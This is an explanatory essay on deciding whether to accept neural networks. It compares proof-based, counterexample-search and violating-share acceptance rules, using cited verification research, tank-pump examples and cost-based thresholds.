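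Supporters of proof answer that AI will become much better at mathematics, so the past difficulty of formal methods is a poor guide to the future. Attackers will also become more capable, which makes testing less reliable. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an automated system that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same job. The speaker's team then proved, in the programming language Dafny, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. He proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them.

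The addition example avoids the difficulty of analysing attention, but the proof applies to the extracted program, not the network. To rely on it, engineers would have to run the program instead of the network or separately prove that the two always agree. Addition also has an exact definition, so the example doesn't answer Dickson's objection. Better automated mathematics would help find proofs, and perhaps build models of the world, but it could not supply missing measurements. The comparison with drugs supports a weaker requirement than proof. Regulators approve drugs on the statistical results of trials, which are closer to Wu and Hilton's estimates than to a formal bound.

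Even for two aircraft, the proof for turning advisories needed a model of the world in which the intruder never turned. The harm from a language model's answer depends on what its readers do with it, which is far harder to describe. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees about harm in the world at large, but weaker against narrower specifications, such as a rule that an AI system controlling a pump must never order more than 12 litres per second. Engineers can state and check such a limit without modelling everything else.

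## Deciding which networks to accept

Even for a specification as simple as a maximum pump rate, a verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. An assessor must then accept or reject the network without knowing whether it is safe, meaning that it meets the specification, or dangerous. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Safe network | correct | false rejection |
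| Dangerous network | false admission | correct |

A test can avoid all false admissions by rejecting every network, or all false rejections by accepting every network, so a useful test has to keep both errors rare. Reducing one usually increases the other, unless the assessor uses more computation.

### Three acceptance rules

The strictest rule accepts a network only if a verifier proves that it meets the specification. A more lenient rule accepts it unless a search finds a counterexample. The two rules differ only when the verifier cannot determine whether the network meets the specification.

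A verifier can leave many cases undecided. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that networks that read handwritten digits were locally robust around individual images. For a six-layer network and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, it proved 102 of 840 cases, found counterexamples in 507 and ran out of time in 231. The strict rule, which accepts only proved cases, would therefore accept 12 per cent of the 840, and the lenient rule, which also accepts undecided cases, would accept 40 per cent. The true share of robust cases lies between the two.

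A third rule accepts the network if its violating share, the probability that it breaks the specification on an input drawn from a stated distribution, is below a threshold. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that a verifier may return "unsafe" both for a network that breaks the specification only in a small area around the counterexample and for one that breaks it in many large areas.

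| Rule | When it rejects a safe network | When it accepts a dangerous network |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only if proved | the bounds are too loose, or time runs out | never, if the proof covers the system in use |
| Accept if no counterexample is found | never, if every reported counterexample is genuine | the search misses every violation |
| Accept if the violating share is below a threshold | the upper limit on the share is too loose | the share is small but not zero, or the estimate is too low |

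### What a clean set of random tests shows

The simplest way to limit the violating share is to test random inputs. If the share is v, each test misses the violations with probability 1 − v, and n independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for v gives

v = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

If n random tests find no violations, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of inputs that cause violations is at most about ln(1/δ)/n. With a larger share, the probability of finding no violations in n tests would be below δ. For 10,000 tests and 99 per cent confidence, the limit is ln(100)/10,000, or 0.046 per cent.

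That sounds small, but a region can be wide in every direction and still have little volume. Suppose that a network has five inputs and gives dangerous outputs throughout a cube that spans a fifth of each input's range. The cube fills 0.2⁵ of the allowed input range, or 0.032 per cent, which is below the limit. All 10,000 tests miss it with a probability of about 4 per cent. Smaller cubes, or cubes in more dimensions, are much easier to miss:

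| Dangerous region | Share of the allowed input range | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each of 5 inputs | 0.032% | 4% |
| A tenth of each of 5 inputs | 0.001% | 90% |
| Half of each of 20 inputs | 0.0001% | 99% |

The 99 per cent confidence describes the test procedure, not any particular network that passes. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each with a dangerous cube of the first kind, and submits them one after another until one passes. Each network has a 4 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 56 per cent. An assessor can allow for this by dividing δ by the number of submissions. With 20 submissions, keeping the limit at 0.046 per cent takes about 16,500 tests per network instead of 10,000. The correction fails if the developer retrains on the test inputs, because they are then no longer a fresh random sample.

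### Why the share depends on the distribution

The original tank network, with its large spike, breaks the 12-litre limit at water levels between about 3.22 and 3.79 metres. If all levels from 0 to 10 metres are equally likely, it breaks the limit in 5.8 per cent of cases, and 10,000 random tests are practically certain to find the spike. But if only one reading in 10,000 falls between 3 and 4 metres, that figure drops to about 0.006 per cent, and 10,000 tests drawn from realistic readings miss the spike more than half the time.

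Sampling water levels evenly is better for finding the spike, while sampling them from a realistic distribution is better for estimating how often the pump would exceed the limit. Neither method gives the right share of violations after conditions change. For example, if a drought keeps the water between 3 and 4 metres for a week, more than half of that week's readings could lead to a violation.

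The share of random test inputs that violate the property is almost meaningless if an adversary chooses the inputs in use. An adversary who knows one violating input can submit it repeatedly, raising the share to as much as 100 per cent whatever the tests showed. The same applies to rare prompts for language models. Random tests therefore suit faults that occur by chance, and only when the test distribution resembles the one in use.

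### Counting violating inputs

Quantitative verification measures how much of the input range breaks a specification. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) does this for binarised networks, whose weights and neuron outputs can only be +1 or −1. Each input is a list of yes-or-no values, so the number of inputs is finite. The paper's program, NPAQ, translates the network and the specification into a logical formula whose solutions are the inputs to count. It then divides the solutions at random into small groups of roughly equal size, counts one group, and multiplies by the number of groups to estimate the total.

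With the default settings, NPAQ's estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80 per cent confidence. NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of 1,056 problems within 24 hours each, on networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some problems had 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, too many to run one by one.

Baluta and colleagues estimated how often changing up to two pixels of a small black-and-white digit image would change a neural network's answer. Of four network designs, the least accurate, at 76 per cent on test images, gave a different answer for 11.1 per cent of these changes on average. The most accurate, at 88 per cent, did so for 13.2 per cent. By these estimates, choosing by accuracy would not have given the more robust network, but the estimates are guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.8, so the true order could be reversed.

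An acceptance test has to allow for that factor, so with a threshold of 1 per cent it could accept a network only if the counted share were below 0.56 per cent. An 80 per cent confidence level is also low for a safety decision, and improving the guarantee takes much longer. In three counts from a study of fairness, tightening the factor from 1.8 to 1.1 took 11 to 26 times as long and changed the results by less than 10 per cent. At the tighter setting, raising the confidence to 99 per cent took almost five times as long again for two of the counts, and the third exceeded 24 hours. The default estimates appear to be more accurate than guaranteed, but an assessor can rely only on the guarantee.

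### Finding the safe regions by sampling

Marzari and colleagues also locate the safe inputs. Their method, ε-ProVe, starts with the whole region in the specification and runs the network at 3,500 random points:

1. If every output meets the specification, the program marks the region as safe.
2. If every output breaks it, the program marks the region as unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, the program splits the region in two and tests each half with new points, until the pieces reach a chosen minimum size.

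The guarantee comes from the same formula as for simple random tests, with δ shared among all the regions. With 3,500 points per region and up to 10,000 regions, there is 99.9 per cent confidence that no region marked as safe contains more than 0.5 per cent of violating inputs. The results include a robot that navigates without a map and two of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks:

| Network | Inputs | Safe share from ε-ProVe | Time | Safe share from another method |
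|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact count, 234 min) |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (a million random tests) |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property 2 | 5 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (a million random tests) |
| ACAS Xu 3.3, property 2 | 5 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (a million random tests) |

A conventional verifier confirmed the last result. For the other ACAS Xu network, the random tests gave an estimated violating share of 0.75 per cent, so the network would be accepted at a 1 per cent threshold. ε-ProVe leaves 2.53 per cent of the region unmarked, and up to 0.5 per cent of the marked part may also violate the property. Its upper limit on the violating share is therefore about 3 per cent, and the network would be rejected at the same threshold. However, ε-ProVe also gives the engineer a map of the safe regions, which simple random tests do not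 provide and which could guide retraining.

The 0.5 per cent allowance means that ε-ProVe can miss a small dangerous region. The cube that fills 0.032 per cent of a five-input range has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the first 3,500 points. If it contains none, ε-ProVe would mark the whole range as safe without violating its guarantee.

### Certain limits on a probability

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) replaces the samples with linear bounds. Its program divides the input range into boxes and tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely violating. The total probability of the violating boxes is a lower limit on the violating share, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper limit. The program then splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling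 those can narrow the gap between the limits most.

For the original tank network with all levels equally likely, a verifier can prove every level outside the range from 3 to 4 metres safe, so at most 10 per cent of levels are unsafe. If it splits that metre into quarters, it can prove that the pump runs too fast throughout the middle two, so at least 5 per cent are unsafe. It can then halve the two outer quarters and prove one half of each safe, which lowers the upper limit to 7.5 per cent. The true share is 5.8 per cent.

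An assessor can stop as soon as both limits fall on the same side of the threshold. The limits are certain, but they depend on the stated input distribution. This distribution need not be uniform, as long as the program can calculate the probability of a box.

Boetius and colleagues report that their method took an average of 21 seconds on a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems that took an earlier method 33 minutes. They also built eight harder problems from census data, with one to eight inputs, and solved seven of them within an hour. Like other methods that split the input range, theirs probably can't handle whole images.

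### Why safe networks fail

Loose bounds, such as those from plain interval arithmetic on the toy network with a spike, are one cause of false rejection. Splitting the region tightens them but takes time, so loose bounds often show up as timeouts. In the digit study by Afzal and colleagues, timeouts rose steeply with network depth. At the larger pixel change, the verifier timed out on 16 of 993 cases for the two-layer network and 231 of 840 for the six-layer one. For three networks that classify photographs, it proved 37 cases and left 136 undecided.

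Faster search helps a little. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* observes that bounds usually improve each time a verifier splits another ReLU. Its program skips ahead several splits, checks whether the bounds are tight enough, and searches back for the point where they first were. This reduced average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent on problems with digits and photographs. If each further split doubles the work, a 30 per cent reduction makes room for only about half a split more in the same time.

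Another cause is a counterexample that an expert would not call a violation. For example, a small change can make an ambiguous 0 look like a 6. A network that then answers "6" is not locally robust, but it has made no clear mistake.

To find out how often counterexamples are misleading, Afzal and colleagues replaced the human expert with a committee of other networks, nine for digits and 13 for photographs. They counted a counterexample as misleading if at least about 30 per cent of the committee agreed with the network's new answer. Over all the results, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7 per cent) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4 per cent) were misleading. The paper gives rates of 6.9 per cent for digits and 1.95 per cent for photographs, but these match only the first set of results in each group.

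The researchers also checked one set of digit results by hand. Of the 48 counterexamples that the committee had classed as misleading, 13 were genuine errors, and of the 647 it had classed as genuine, 44 were misleading. In total, 79 of the 695 counterexamples were misleading, or 11.4 per cent, although the paper states 12.86 per cent. In a similar check of photographs, 5.7 per cent were misleading.

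A network may still be unsafe when the verifier returns a misleading counterexample, because the same neighbourhood may also contain a genuine one. Afzal and colleagues changed the specification to allow any label that the committee considered reasonable for the original image, then ran the verifier again. For the digit network they had checked by hand, the number of proved cases rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. In most of the other cases, the verifier found a counterexample outside the allowed labels. Misleading counterexamples therefore caused few false rejections here. The committee had also excused 13 real errors, so relaxing the specification could lead a test to accept a network that makes them.

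### How a dangerous network can pass with a proof

A proof prevents us from accepting a network that should be rejected only if the specification covers everything that matters. For example, a network that always outputs 0 meets the tank's specification but lets the tank overflow.

A specification can also be empty, meaning that no input satisfies it. This can happen if an engineer enters one distance limit in feet and the other in metres, which may put the lower limit above the upper one. A verifier can then prove anything about the network's outputs. Boetius and colleagues recommend checking that the input region has a probability above zero before running the verifier. An assessor can also submit a deliberately faulty network to see whether it fails verification.

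A network in use may also receive inputs outside the range that a proof covers. The later fuel-gauge proof did not cover the 3 per cent of readings with unusually large noise, and one recorded glucose history fell outside the limits meant to include every plausible history. If a network provably meets its specification for all inputs inside a box, it can violate the specification no more often than inputs fall outside that box. Software can check each input by comparing every value with its lower and upper limits, but engineers still have to decide what the system should do when the check fails.

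### Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network

A verifier that ignores floating-point rounding may also report a proof that does not hold. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers.

Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, report that several leading verifiers give unsound results for this reason. Their program, JET, rounds its limits outwards and runs on graphics processors. Other programs also round outwards, but some of them pass difficult cases to optimisation software that may not round outwards. The verifier PyRAT controls its rounding on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, because the software library it uses there doesn't allow it.

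JET narrows the range of each neuron by calculating forwards from the inputs and backwards from the required output, then splits any box that remains undecided. If it cannot settle a box before reaching a minimum width of about a millionth, it may return "unknown". Careful rounding therefore prevents some false admissions but can cause a few more false rejections. Tsao and Talbot describe their results as preliminary. They tested JET on networks built from logic puzzles, not ones trained for a practical task.

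Careful rounding inside the verifier does not fully solve the problem, because the deployed network rounds too. JET's limits enclose the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such limits need not hold for the deployed network. Its output depends on the number format, the hardware and the order of the additions, which can change from run to run on parallel processors. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks in general.

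The differences are usually small in an honestly trained network, so a proof with some margin will probably still hold. But Szász and colleagues showed that the differences can be arbitrarily large in a network designed to mislead a verifier. A margin therefore gives little protection against a dishonest supplier, and the assessor has to include the hardware and software in the test.

One option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point and has rounding errors that engineers can bound. If the deployed software always gives the same output for the same input, another option is to round the inputs to a grid and run the software at every grid point. A search for counterexamples should also run the deployed software, so that it reports only real violations.

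### Choosing a threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an undecided network is dangerous, A the cost of a false admission and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the network has an expected cost of pA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p < R/(A + R).

Suppose that wrongly rejecting a network costs £50,000 in retraining and delay, and wrongly accepting one costs £5 million. The assessor should then accept a network only if p, the probability that it should be rejected, is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

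p depends on the share of submitted networks that are dangerous as well as on the test results. Suppose half the submitted networks have the dangerous cube that fills 0.032 per cent of the range, and the other half are safe. After 10,000 clean tests, p has fallen from 50 to 3.9 per cent, so the assessor should still reject. The assessor could accept after about 14,400 clean tests. At 3.9 per cent, rejecting has an expected cost of about £48,000, so a verifier that could determine whether the network is safe would be worth up to that amount.

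The weak point of this calculation is the assumed size of the dangerous region. If the region could be ten times smaller, the assessor would need ten times as many tests. A proof doesn't need this assumption because it covers regions of every size.

If each violation causes a separate loss, the assessor can set a threshold for the violating share itself. For a network that processes N inputs during its lifetime, with a cost of H per violation, accepting is cheaper when

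violating share < R/(N × H).

Suppose the tank's network sets the pump once a minute for ten years, making about 5.3 million decisions. Suppose also that each violation causes £200,000 of damage and that doing without the network costs £50,000. The threshold is then about one violation in 21 million decisions. The original tank network has a realistic violating share of 0.006 per cent, which would be more than 1,000 times the threshold.

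Showing that a network meets this threshold with 99 per cent confidence takes about 97 million tests without a violation. A computer can run that many tests on a small network in minutes, but ten years of real readings would supply only 5.3 million test inputs. The rest would have to come from a simulation, and if it got the frequency of some water level wrong by one in a million, that error would be far larger than the threshold. As the cost of a violation rises, the threshold approaches zero, and in practice only a proof can show that a network meets it.

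### Strict proof or a small violating share

A strict proof needs no assumption about how often each input occurs, so it holds even during a drought or when an attacker chooses the inputs, as long as they stay within the proved range. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are guaranteed to hold over confidence intervals in critical applications such as medicine and autonomous flight, though their own bounds still require an input distribution.

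A strict rule can also cause harm, because rejecting a safe network may leave a worse system in use. ε-ProVe measured the ACAS Xu property that the developers considered too strict, and one of the networks that break it does so on less than 1 per cent of the region. Requiring strict proof is easier to defend when engineers can handle the unproved part separately, for instance with a fallback table, because one undecided box then does not rule out the whole network.

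Baluta and colleagues argue for tolerating a small share of inputs that violate the desired property. Training is partly random, so they are not surprised when a network has some violating inputs, and designers usually claim only that their systems work with high probability. They consider it more informative to ask whether there are enough violations to matter than whether any exist. Engineers already accept small failure probabilities for valves and sensors, and Zakrzewski used a similar argument for testing fuel gauges at random points.

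This comparison with hardware is incomplete because every copy of a network violates the specification at the same inputs, whereas valves usually wear out one at a time. If a thousand tanks use the original pump network, a drought could bring many of them to 3.5 metres in the same week, even though the violating share averaged over ten years is tiny. Tolerating a share of violating inputs is therefore easier to justify when engineers know where those inputs lie and can show that neither the weather nor an attacker is likely to bring many systems to them at once.
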